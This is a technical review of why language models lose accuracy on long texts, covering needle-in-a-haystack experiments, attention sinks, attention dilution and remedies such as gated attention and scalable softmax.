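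Chroma kept the question and the needle fixed and varied only the text around them, which came from essays by the investor Paul Graham or from research papers. It tested each combination at eight lengths and 11 needle positions. Needle position made no notable difference, unlike in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

The wording of the needle mattered more. For each question, Chroma wrote eight needles that all gave an answer but resembled the question to different degrees. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles that resembled the question least. These needles were not too hard in themselves, because the better models could answer with any of the eight in short texts.

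Chroma also added distractors, sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor contained a professor's advice and another contained the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models often gave no answer in uncertain cases, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

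All 18 models that Chroma tested did better at finding a needle among shuffled sentences than in a coherent essay, although both versions had the same sentences and the same length. Chroma had expected that the needle might stand out more in the essay, and it offers no firm explanation for the result. A model's accuracy at a given length therefore depends on the kind of text around the needle.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The models answered each question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before the answer helped with both versions, but the models still did better with the short one.

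In the last experiment, models had to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in it. All of the models got worse as the text grew, and some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit. The task probably tests counting more than retrieval, because a head that matches on content can't distinguish between copies of the same word, and the output grows with the input.

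As of July 2026, Chroma's report covered only models from 2025 and earlier. Its experiments are good evidence that text length affected those models' accuracy, but they don't show whether the models failed to find the relevant information or found it and failed to use it.

### When a model can recite the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from failures of retrieval. They took problems that models can usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. They put the evidence first and kept it in one piece so that it would be easy to find. They asked the model to solve the problem in one run and to recite the evidence and the question in another, counting a single wrong character as a failure.

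The main tests used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on four tasks: adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). For GSM8K, the evidence also included worked reasoning steps.

Du and colleagues then repeated the test with three other kinds of input. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, then masked the inserted tokens so that the model could not attend to them. Finally, they put the spaces before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. The table gives the change in percentage points after adding 30,000 tokens, rounded to whole numbers.

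| Model and task | Reciting, essays between | Solving, essays between | Solving, spaces between | Solving, masked tokens between | Solving, spaces before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | −17 | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −10 | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0 | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −11 | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |
| Mistral, sums | −1 | −66 | −28 | −34 | −17 |
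| Mistral, GSM8K | −11 | −34 | −30 | −15 | −8 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −29 | −20 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | +10 | −35 | −11 | −8 | −10 |

Recitation usually got worse as well, so "perfect retrieval" is too strong a description of most rows, but two rows clearly support the claim. Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, with or without the essays, but adding the essays lowered its accuracy from 63% to 39%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Llama lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Mistral recited 99% of the lists of variables, yet its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. Mistral's text was close to the 32,000-token limit of its context window, whereas Llama's window holds 128,000 tokens.

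The last two columns point to different causes. Masked tokens can't take attention weight away from the evidence, but they still put 30,000 positions between it and the question. When the evidence is right before the question, the distance is short, but the spaces are still visible and can attract attention weight. Accuracy fell in both conditions, for both models and all four tasks, so greater distance and extra visible tokens probably each lower it.

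Neither condition resembles ordinary text. A model may do badly with thousands of spaces, or with a sudden jump in position, simply because its training included few such inputs. The exact sizes of the drops are also uncertain, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With masked tokens, Llama's score on the sums fell by 70 points at 26,250 tokens but by only 50 at 30,000.

Du and colleagues also tested three larger commercial models, but only with spaces between the evidence and the question. Accuracy mostly held up better in these models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got all the sums right at every length. On GSM8K with 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, well below what guessing would give, so it probably stopped answering in the required form. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for these models, partly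 because the models sometimes refused to recite.

If length itself lowers accuracy, shortening the text should help. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence, then gave it the question and that recitation in a new prompt without the long text. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36% to 67%. Some of this gain was unrelated to length, because the method also raised accuracy from 71% to 76% without the essays. Even so, the loss from adding the essays shrank from 35 points to about 10.

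The gains for GPT-4o were much smaller. On the harder of two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark, its accuracy rose from 68% to 72% at 32,000 tokens and from 63% to 65% at 128,000. On the easier task, its accuracy did not improve at 128,000. The method also depends on accurate recitation, because the second prompt can't supply a necessary fact that the model left out.

### Failing to find and failing to use

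Du and colleagues measured reciting and solving in separate runs. A model recites one token at a time, and at each step a head only has to locate the next token, much as an induction head does. On MMLU, the model had to answer with only the number of the correct option, so it had to combine everything relevant in the problem without writing any of it down. Successful recitation therefore shows that the model can retrieve the information, but not that its heads did so in the run that produced the wrong answer.

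Du and colleagues give a more conclusive example, in which the model found the evidence but failed to use it. After 25,000 spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and that x3 equals x2 plus 46, then wrote that it could not work out x3 because it lacked the value of x2.

Most wrong answers are harder to interpret. In Chroma's test with conversation histories, Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. It answered that the history didn't provide the dates, although they were there. Any of three causes could have produced this answer. Perhaps no head gave the dates enough weight, or the heads fetched them but later layers failed to connect them with the two events. The model may also have had the right answer available and declined to give it because it was uncertain.

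Veseli and colleagues attributed most of the effect of position on reasoning to failures to find the evidence, while Du and colleagues attributed the losses they measured to length itself. These findings are compatible, since Veseli and colleagues moved the evidence and Du and colleagues added text around it. But both studies inferred what the model had found from its answer to a separate prompt. A more direct test would adjust the attention weights, as Hsieh and colleagues did to correct for position, and check whether this corrects wrong answers in long texts.

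## Why heads attend to the first token

In most trained language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention weight than any other, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) called such a token an attention sink. In Llama-2-7B, the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave the first token more than half of its attention weight, except in the two lowest layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that a 15-billion-parameter model put an average of 46.7% of its attention weight on the first token, and 83% in one layer.

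Deleting the first token can wreck the model's output, even though the token is often just a marker that opens the text and attention to it looks wasted. Researchers still disagree about whether models handle long texts better with attention sinks or without them.

### Deleting the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues wanted to keep a chatbot running through an endless conversation, which requires limiting the key-value cache. Window attention does this by keeping only the most recent tokens. It works until the text outgrows the cache and the first tokens drop out. The model's predictions then get much worse, and in some models they collapse.

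The table shows the perplexity of four models on 400,000 tokens of books, with different numbers of the first tokens kept in the cache. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The total size of the cache was the same in each row, so each first token kept took the place of a recent one.

| Model | Cache size | None kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
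|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping the first four tokens, but only Llama-2-7B needed that many, and one was enough for the other three models. The researchers suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts don't all start with the same one, but they apply this explanation to all four models, so it doesn't account for the difference. Dropping the first tokens raised Falcon's perplexity by about half and Llama's by a factor of 350.

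The content of the first tokens hardly matters. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with window attention and 5.40 when the first four tokens stayed in the cache. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60.

The StreamingLLM method therefore keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, and renumbers their positions. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 while the model is working on token 9, StreamingLLM numbers those seven tokens and the new one 0 to 7. The distance between tokens never exceeds the cache size, however long the text gets. Perplexity stayed stable over four million tokens, and generating each token was up to 22 times faster than with the main alternative, which recomputes the whole window at every step.

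StreamingLLM keeps the output fluent across four million tokens, but that figure is not a context length, because the model has no access to anything that has left the cache. In one test, Xiao and colleagues asked a version of Llama-2-7B about facts a fixed distance back. With 2,048 tokens in the cache, accuracy was 86% at a distance of 460 tokens, 75% at 1,840 and zero at 2,300. Doubling the cache raised accuracy at 2,300 tokens to 62%, but at 4,600 it was again zero.

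A larger cache didn't always improve accuracy, even when it contained the fact. With a cache of 16,384 tokens, accuracy at a distance of 2,300 was only 40.5%. This agrees with Du and colleagues' later finding that extra text can lower accuracy by itself.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Xiao and colleagues trace sinks to the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. A head that responds to departure times, for example, has nothing relevant to attend to at most positions in most texts. It must still distribute all its weight, and whatever it attends to affects what it adds to the running state.

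Suppose this head gives all 50,000 tokens in the ferry document a score of 0 at a position where no time is needed. It then writes the average of their irrelevant values. If the first token instead has a score of 12, it takes 76% of the weight, because exp(12) is about 163,000. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head writes only a quarter of what it otherwise would. When the user asks about the ferry and "6:40" gets a score of 15, that token takes 94% of the weight and the first token's share falls to 5%. The first token therefore acts as a threshold: the head writes much only when another token scores well above it.

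The example also shows why deleting the first token does so much harm. The deletion removes the largest term from the softmax's denominator, so in a head that should have written little, every other weight becomes about four times larger. If the sink had 99% of the weight, the others would become a hundred times larger. Weights grow like this in most heads of most layers at once.

A sink shrinks the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, whether or not they are relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes the 46.7% figure as almost half of the model's reading capacity. This overstates the loss, because much of that weight probably belongs to heads that had nothing useful to read at that position.

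Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined the vectors involved in Llama-3-8B. From an early layer onwards, the first token's key and value are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key should lead to low scores, since

score = |query| × |key| × cos(angle between them) / √d

but the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, and this more than makes up for its length. Because it matches almost any query, Gu and colleagues describe it as a bias, something close to a constant added to the head's calculation. The short value means that the head writes little when it attends there.

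Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had an extra learned key. Its value was fixed at zero, so weight on it added nothing to the head's output. They counted a head as having a sink on a token if that token received more than 30% of the head's attention weight, averaged over the positions in a 64-token text that could attend to it. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. In the modified model, 73% had one on the extra key and none had one on the first token, and the model predicted text just as well. When they replaced the zero value with a large enough vector, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and 26% had one on the first token. So heads seem to need a place where they can put weight with little effect on their output.

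They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight separately, without making the weights sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.10 instead of 3.07. Small models that used the sigmoid but rescaled the weights to sum to one developed sinks, which is good evidence that the fixed total is a large part of the cause.

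### How the first token gets its special key

The causal mask partly explains why the sink is usually the first token, since only that token is visible from every position. The first token also attends only to itself, so no other token affects its state. However, when Gu and colleagues put the same token second or third in every training text, the sink moved to that token.

In models trained with window attention, the sink was on the actual first token. Once that token left the window, the oldest visible token usually did not become a sink. This fits the failure Xiao and colleagues observed, because the oldest token left in a cache was computed with other text before it and lacks the special key.

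*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces that key to massive activations, a few numbers in the first token's running state that are thousands of times larger than usual. They appear in the middle layers of many language models and mostly come from one or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. Each layer only adds to the running state, so the huge numbers remain until blocks near the end cancel them. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text.

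Before each attention block, the model rescales the running state to a standard length. If a state has 4,096 numbers, one of them 3,000 and the rest about 1, rescaling turns the large one into 64 and the others into about 0.02. This erases nearly everything specific to the token, so any token with massive activations has almost the same input to attention, and almost the same key, in every text. In some heads this key lies closer to most queries than ordinary keys do, and these heads develop sinks. Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in a similar way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

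Text that repeats a single token tests this account. Every position attends only to copies of the same token, so all positions end up in the same state as the first. Gu and colleagues found that no head in Llama-3-8B had a first-token sink on such texts, compared with 99% of heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time to identify cause and effect. They counted heads with a sink using the same 30% threshold on 64-token texts.

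| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
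| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

The second and third rows show that sinks don't require massive activations. With the bounded function, the largest activation fell by 96%, yet more heads had a sink than before, and the sink was still the first token. In the last two rows, activations were larger but fewer heads had sinks. Massive activations are one way to give the first token a constant key, and models learn another way when the architecture prevents massive activations.

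### Sinks in longer texts

Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink tends to fall as the text gets longer, especially with a stricter threshold. A small part of this fall is arithmetic, because a head that spread its weight evenly would give the first token an average of 7% in a 64-token text but only 0.2% in a 4,096-token text. The average is higher in short texts because the earliest positions, which can attend to only a few tokens, make up more of the text.

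Competition from other tokens probably matters more. In the ferry example, the sink's score of 12 gives it 76% of the weight among 50,000 tokens but would give it only 14% among a million. The threshold therefore gets weaker as the text grows, unless the model raises the sink's score. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues still often saw more than half of the weight on the first token at 4,096 tokens.

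The most surprising result in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* is in the last two rows of the table. A language model normally learns from its predictions at every position, including those with only a few tokens before them. Sun and colleagues left the early positions out of the training loss. When the model learned only from predictions with at least 1,023 tokens before them, the share of heads with a sink dropped from 46% to 13%. With a minimum of 2,047 tokens, it was 1.2%.

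*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* concludes that sinks are mainly a by-product of training on short contexts. It argues that the first token gives a head an easy way to ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. It also reports that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink, though in models of only about a million parameters.

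The conclusion has two problems. First, Sun and colleagues measured sinks on 64-token texts in every model, but the models in the last two rows had never been trained to make predictions at those positions. The drop may only reflect how those models behave on unfamiliar input. Second, the explanation is hard to reconcile with the result. A head at position 3,000 has far more distant text to ignore than one at position 50, and at both positions many next words depend mainly on nearby text. If sinks exist to block out distant text, training on late positions should preserve them.

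These models still had massive activations, larger than usual, which hints that the first token kept a special role. Sinks may well be common beyond position 1,024, where the models did learn to predict, but the 64-token measurement could not have detected them.

### Replacing the sink

If heads need a way to produce little output, the architecture can provide one directly. The simplest proposal, from Evan Miller in 2023, adds 1 to the softmax denominator. This is equivalent to adding a token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way and found that it still relied on the first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 when they kept none of them and 18.01 when they kept the first four.

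The fixed score is a likely reason. Among 50,000 tokens that also score 0, the extra token would receive 0.002% of the weight, so the model would have to lower all the other scores far below 0 for the extra token to be useful. A learned placeholder token at the start of every training text worked better. With that token and 1,023 recent ones in the cache, perplexity was 18.01, and keeping more early tokens did not improve it.

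OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, replace the fixed 1 with a number that each head learns in training:

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(scoreₘ))

Here b is the head's learned sink score. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, and the remainder has no value vector. A head with a large b attends substantially to a token only if that token's score is high. The extra keys that Gu and colleagues tested are similar to this design, and their success is some evidence for it, but an extra key's score can vary between queries, whereas b is the same for all queries. Because b also stays the same as the text grows, a learned sink is at best a partial remedy for dilution.

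Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, or each component of the output by its own such number. The model computes this gate from the running state at the current position, so a head's output can be close to zero wherever it attends. Sun and colleagues found that adding a gate of this kind to each head reduced the share of heads with a sink to 6.4% without raising perplexity, while a gate with a fixed setting left it at 41.3%. They conclude that a sink is itself a kind of gate, which models learn when they have no other way to switch a head on or off depending on the context.

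Qiu and colleagues, who introduced this kind of gate in 2025, obtained a similar result in a much larger model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that the weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate, the activations still shrank, but 30.1% of the weight stayed on the first token. A shared gate can't switch off one head and leave the others on, so the heads presumably still relied on the sink.

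The effect may depend on scale, because gating did not produce it in the later paper's million-parameter models. Developers have still adopted gating. Kimi K3 has a gate in each of its 24 full-range attention layers, while its other 69 layers use linear attention, which keeps only a fixed-size state.

### Do sinks help with long texts?

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, report that models with stronger sinks do better on long texts. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that differ only in small design choices. They trained each model on 140 billion tokens of ordinary data, then on 10 billion tokens from texts 64,000 tokens long. The models performed very similarly on short texts, but their scores at 32,000 tokens on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

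Four choices lowered the scores:

- rescaling queries and keys to a standard length, known as QK norm
- sharing keys and values between heads
- limiting three out of four layers to a window of 4,096 tokens
- starting with training texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

The effects compounded. Sliding windows lowered the score by about one point in a model where each head had its own keys and values, but by nine points on average in models where heads shared them. The number of the four choices used in a model accounted for 67% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.67).

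Bertsch and colleagues then measured how much attention each model gave to the first 100 tokens of long documents. Models that gave these tokens more attention tended to have better long-context scores (R² = 0.38). This moderate correlation doesn't show that sinks help, because models with QK norm and models with sliding windows both had weaker sinks and lower scores, and either design choice could have caused both effects. QK norm also limits how large an attention score can get, which would make it harder for a head to single out any token, whether the sink or the evidence. Consistent with this, the models with QK norm put less weight on the needle in a needle test. The first 100 tokens also include real content, so some of the attention measured may not belong to a sink.

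OlmPool gives little evidence on how sinks affect the heads that fetch facts. Across the models, attention to the needle just before the answer correlated at most slightly with benchmark scores. Bertsch and colleagues also looked for retrieval heads by checking which heads attended to the needle while the model reproduced it, and found very low retrieval scores in all 26 models. They suggest that the models may be too weak for the test, or that something else governs long-context ability this early in training.

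Results from gated attention suggest the opposite. When Qiu and colleagues extended their models beyond the length used in training, the version with the gate, which has almost no sink, scored 58.8 on the RULER benchmark at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the version without the gate. But the gate also lets the model adjust every head's output to the current context, which might improve long-context performance whether or not the sink disappears.

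The two results can be reconciled. Bertsch and colleagues describe sinks as the default solution for models without a gate or similar mechanism. None of the OlmPool models had a gate, so weak sinks may have left their heads with no good way to write little. Gated models don't have this problem. On this reading, handling long texts depends on whether a head can switch itself off, and the sink is one of several ways to do it.

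If that is right, removing the sink from a trained model without replacing it should hurt performance. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tried this on two models that process video, sound and text. They set the largest number in the sink token's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to it. Accuracy fell on both tests in both models, from 65.8% to 61.3% in the mildest case and from 51.7% to 37.8% in the worst. The freed attention weight evidently did not go where it was needed. The tests used questions about videos, not long documents, and they don't show how a model trained without sinks would perform.

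A head's average weight on the sink is a poor guide to its importance, though some researchers regard heads with high sink weight as idle and delete them to save computation. Yoo and colleagues disabled individual heads that gave most of their weight to the sink. Disabling a head with 76% of its weight on the sink raised the combined score on two tests by 1.4 points, while disabling one with 78% lowered it by 3.9. High sink weight in a useful head is expected under the threshold account, because a head that responds to something rare will attend to the first token most of the time. Even retrieval heads fall back on the first token when recall fails.

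## How attention spreads thinner as tokens are added

A sink takes the most attention away from relevant tokens, but other tokens take some too. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, each added token takes some weight from the tokens already there, even if its own score is low. Researchers call the resulting loss of weight on relevant tokens dilution, dispersion or attention fading. It is less clear how much of the trouble with long texts this loss explains.

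### The arithmetic

Suppose that one token holds the evidence, and that its score exceeds the scores of the other N − 1 tokens, all equal, by d. Its weight is then

weight = e^d / (e^d + N − 1)

With d = 8, e^d is about 2,981. The token gets 0.75 of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.003 among a million, even though its key and the query stay the same.

To keep half of the weight, the token has to balance all the others together, so e^d must equal N − 1:

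d = ln(N − 1)

The gap a head needs is 6.9 points at 1,000 tokens, 9.2 at 10,000 and 13.8 at a million. It grows with the logarithm of the length, so each tenfold increase adds 2.3 points, and the gap at a million tokens is only twice the gap at a thousand.

Real distractors vary in score, and those that score closest to the evidence reduce its weight the most. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved that if m distractors score within Δ points of the evidence, the evidence gets a weight of at most 1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ)). A hundred tokens within one point of the evidence therefore limit its weight to 2.6%, whatever the length of the text. About 110,000 tokens scoring eight points below it would have the same effect. This may partly explain why one to four distractor sentences were enough to lower accuracy in Chroma's tests.

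### When weights must disperse

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version. Let δ be the spread, the difference between the highest and lowest score, and let θ be the temperature, a number that divides all scores before the softmax (1 in ordinary attention). Then every weight among n tokens satisfies

weight ≤ (1/n) · e^(δ/θ)

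If δ has a fixed upper limit, all the weights approach zero as n grows. The proof that such a limit exists follows.

1. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors all lie in some bounded region.
2. The feed-forward blocks are continuous functions, which map a closed, bounded region to another one.
3. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average can't lie outside the region that the values span.
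4. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits however long the text is, and so do their dot products.

The theorem assumes that attention covers the whole text and that the temperature is above zero. It does not apply to a head with a fixed window, because n, the number of tokens the head attends to, stops growing. It also does not apply to sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one.

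The theorem describes one trained model as texts grow ever longer, but it doesn't give the length at which a useful head fails, which depends on the size of the spread, δ. When Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. A head with that spread can put at most 7 or 8% of its weight on any one token at 4,000 tokens, and about 0.3% at 100,000. But the widest spread in the larger model was 32.7, and for such a head the limit rules nothing out until the text has more than 10^14 tokens. The theorem therefore allows a few sharp heads at any practical length, and probably only a few heads fetch facts. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves a similar theorem for another attention operator and notes that its bound, too, becomes informative only when the length far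 exceeds e^(2B), where B limits the size of the scores.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and its attention weights became visibly flatter. Lowering the softmax temperature whenever the weights were spread out raised accuracy by less than four percentage points at every size. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the item with the highest score, but in large sets that is sometimes the wrong item. Dilution and ranking errors can grow together, so they are hard to distinguish using accuracy alone.

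### Ten thousand documents in one prompt

The most detailed measurements of dilution in a working model come from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They turned Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each, into a retriever called BlockSearch. Its prompt contains short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a query. The model must generate the code of the document that answers the query.

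Two design choices help isolate the effect of adding documents. Document tokens attend only to their own document, so adding documents doesn't change how the model encodes the others. Position numbers restart at every document, and the query is always at position 300. The positional distance between the query and the answer document, which normally grows with the text, is therefore the same with 500 documents as with 10,000.

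Gollapudi and colleagues trained the model with 256 documents at a time (roughly 24,000 tokens) and tested it on up to 10,000 documents (about 950,000 tokens). They mostly analysed layer 19, after which the model's choice of first digit is largely fixed. They split that layer's attention output into the part from the answer document and the part from everything else, then divided the length of the first vector by that of the whole output. The table gives this ratio for MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. The second column covers the six heads in the layer that carry the retrieval signal.

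| Documents | Attention weight on the answer document | Its share of layer 19's output | At least one head scores it highest | Model gives the right code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82% | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.74 | – | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 10% | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 1.8% | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only 36%, and most of what remained came from the wrong documents. The outputs for different queries also became much more alike, with their median cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction) rising from 0.47 to 0.90. Later layers therefore received a strong signal that had little to do with the query.

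From 2,500 documents upwards, at least one head in the layer scored the answer document highest more often than the model gave the correct answer. With 5,000 documents, at least one head did so for 33% of queries, while the model answered 18.8% correctly. The 33% is generous because it counts any query where at least one of the 16 heads is right, and the model has no way to identify which one. When Gollapudi and colleagues added the scores from all 16 heads, the answer document came first for only 6% of queries. With 10,000 documents, even the best layer contained a correct head for only 14% of queries.

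### How much of the loss is dilution

Dilution explains only part of the attention that the answer document loses as distractors are added. Gollapudi and colleagues measured the loss in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the weight on the answer document divided by the weight on everything else. Going from 500 to 10,000 documents multiplies the number of documents by 20, which would lower the log-odds by ln 20, or 3.00, if the answer document kept the same lead over a typical distractor. The log-odds fell by 7.94, and the other 4.94 came from a decline in the answer document's score relative to the rest.

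The answer document's highest raw score in the six heads fell from 25.3 to 13.9. The other documents' scores also fell, and the sum of their exponentials shrank about 13-fold even though there were 20 times as many of them. The softmax denominator therefore shrank in these heads, and the answer document's part of it shrank by a much larger factor. This doesn't fit the explanation in Gollapudi and colleagues' main text, that the denominator grows by orders of magnitude.

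The model encodes each document separately, so the answer document's keys are almost the same at every collection size. The document's code changes, but this moved the score by at most 0.17. If the score falls further, the query vector must have changed. The query's running state at layer 19 depends on the information earlier layers took from the documents, and attention in those layers was probably diluted as well. Part of the fall in score may therefore come from that earlier dilution, though Gollapudi and colleagues did not test this.

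*SharpDraft* (2026) also distinguishes the number of keys from the contrast in their scores. It studies speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The larger model accepts fewer drafts as the text grows.

The task also got harder as the collection grew. The full collection contains 24 deliberately similar wrong documents for each of the 400 queries. The smaller collections contain all 400 answer documents plus a random selection of the wrong ones, so a 500-document collection has an average of only 0.25 similar wrong documents per query. That number grows nearly a hundredfold between the 500-document collection and the full one, while the collection itself grows twentyfold.

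Comparing attention with dense retrieval shows how much this matters. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into single vectors and picks the document whose vector is closest to the query's, without applying a softmax over the collection during search. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a dense retriever from the same base model on the same data.

| Documents (MS MARCO) | BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Gemini-3-flash |
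|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 16.2% |

Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model that received no training for the task, falls from 95.0% to 16.2% accuracy. Gollapudi and colleagues treat this as evidence that the collapse is not specific to their model. But Gemini's accuracy stays within four points of the dense retriever's throughout, and dilution can't explain the dense retriever's errors. Most of Gemini's decline could come from the growing number of near-matches, and nobody outside Google can inspect its attention weights to check.

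The case for dilution in BlockSearch is stronger on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. The dense retriever fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, so the answers could still be found, but BlockSearch fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. A second version of BlockSearch, built on SmolLM2-360M, collapsed even earlier, and the answer document's share of the corresponding layer's output fell from 0.64 to zero.

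Both base models are small, and Gollapudi and colleagues trained them only to produce codes. This training lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score on MMLU from 40.2% to 33.6%. The largest test also had about 40 times as many documents as the training prompts, so the results describe a model working with far longer inputs than it was trained on. MSA-4B, a larger retriever trained on much longer inputs, still found 16.0% of the MS MARCO answers among 10,000 documents and 75.5% of those in HotpotQA. Training on long inputs evidently prevents much of the collapse.

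### Multiplying scores by the logarithm of the length

If the required gap grows as ln N, the obvious remedy is to make all gaps grow at that rate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplied every score by s·ln n, where n is the number of visible tokens and s is a number that each head learns. A token whose score exceeds n − 1 equal distractors by d then has the weight

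1 / (1 + (n − 1) · n^(−s·d)) ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − s·d))

As the text grows, the weight approaches one if d is larger than 1/s, but still approaches zero if d is smaller. With the remedy, the threshold that d must exceed is fixed instead of rising with the length of the text.

In the earlier example, if s is chosen so that the multiplier is 1 at 1,000 tokens, the gap of 8 grows to 10.7 at 10,000 tokens and 16 at a million. The weight rises from 0.75 to 0.81 and then 0.90. A gap of 6 is below the threshold of 6.9, so its weight falls from 0.29 at 1,000 tokens to 0.14 at a million.

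Nakanishi chose the logarithm after an experiment in which a 162-million-parameter model learned a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. A logarithmic curve fitted the learned values well. Models trained with the new formula could find a seven-digit number in texts about ten times longer than their training texts. The standard model failed on all but short texts, and at 8,000 tokens none of its heads gave the number a meaningful weight. Switching a finished model to the new formula helped much less than training with it from the start.

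The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is. To reach longer texts, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training, which damaged the standard model even at short lengths. Some of the method's advantage therefore comes from tolerating that change better.

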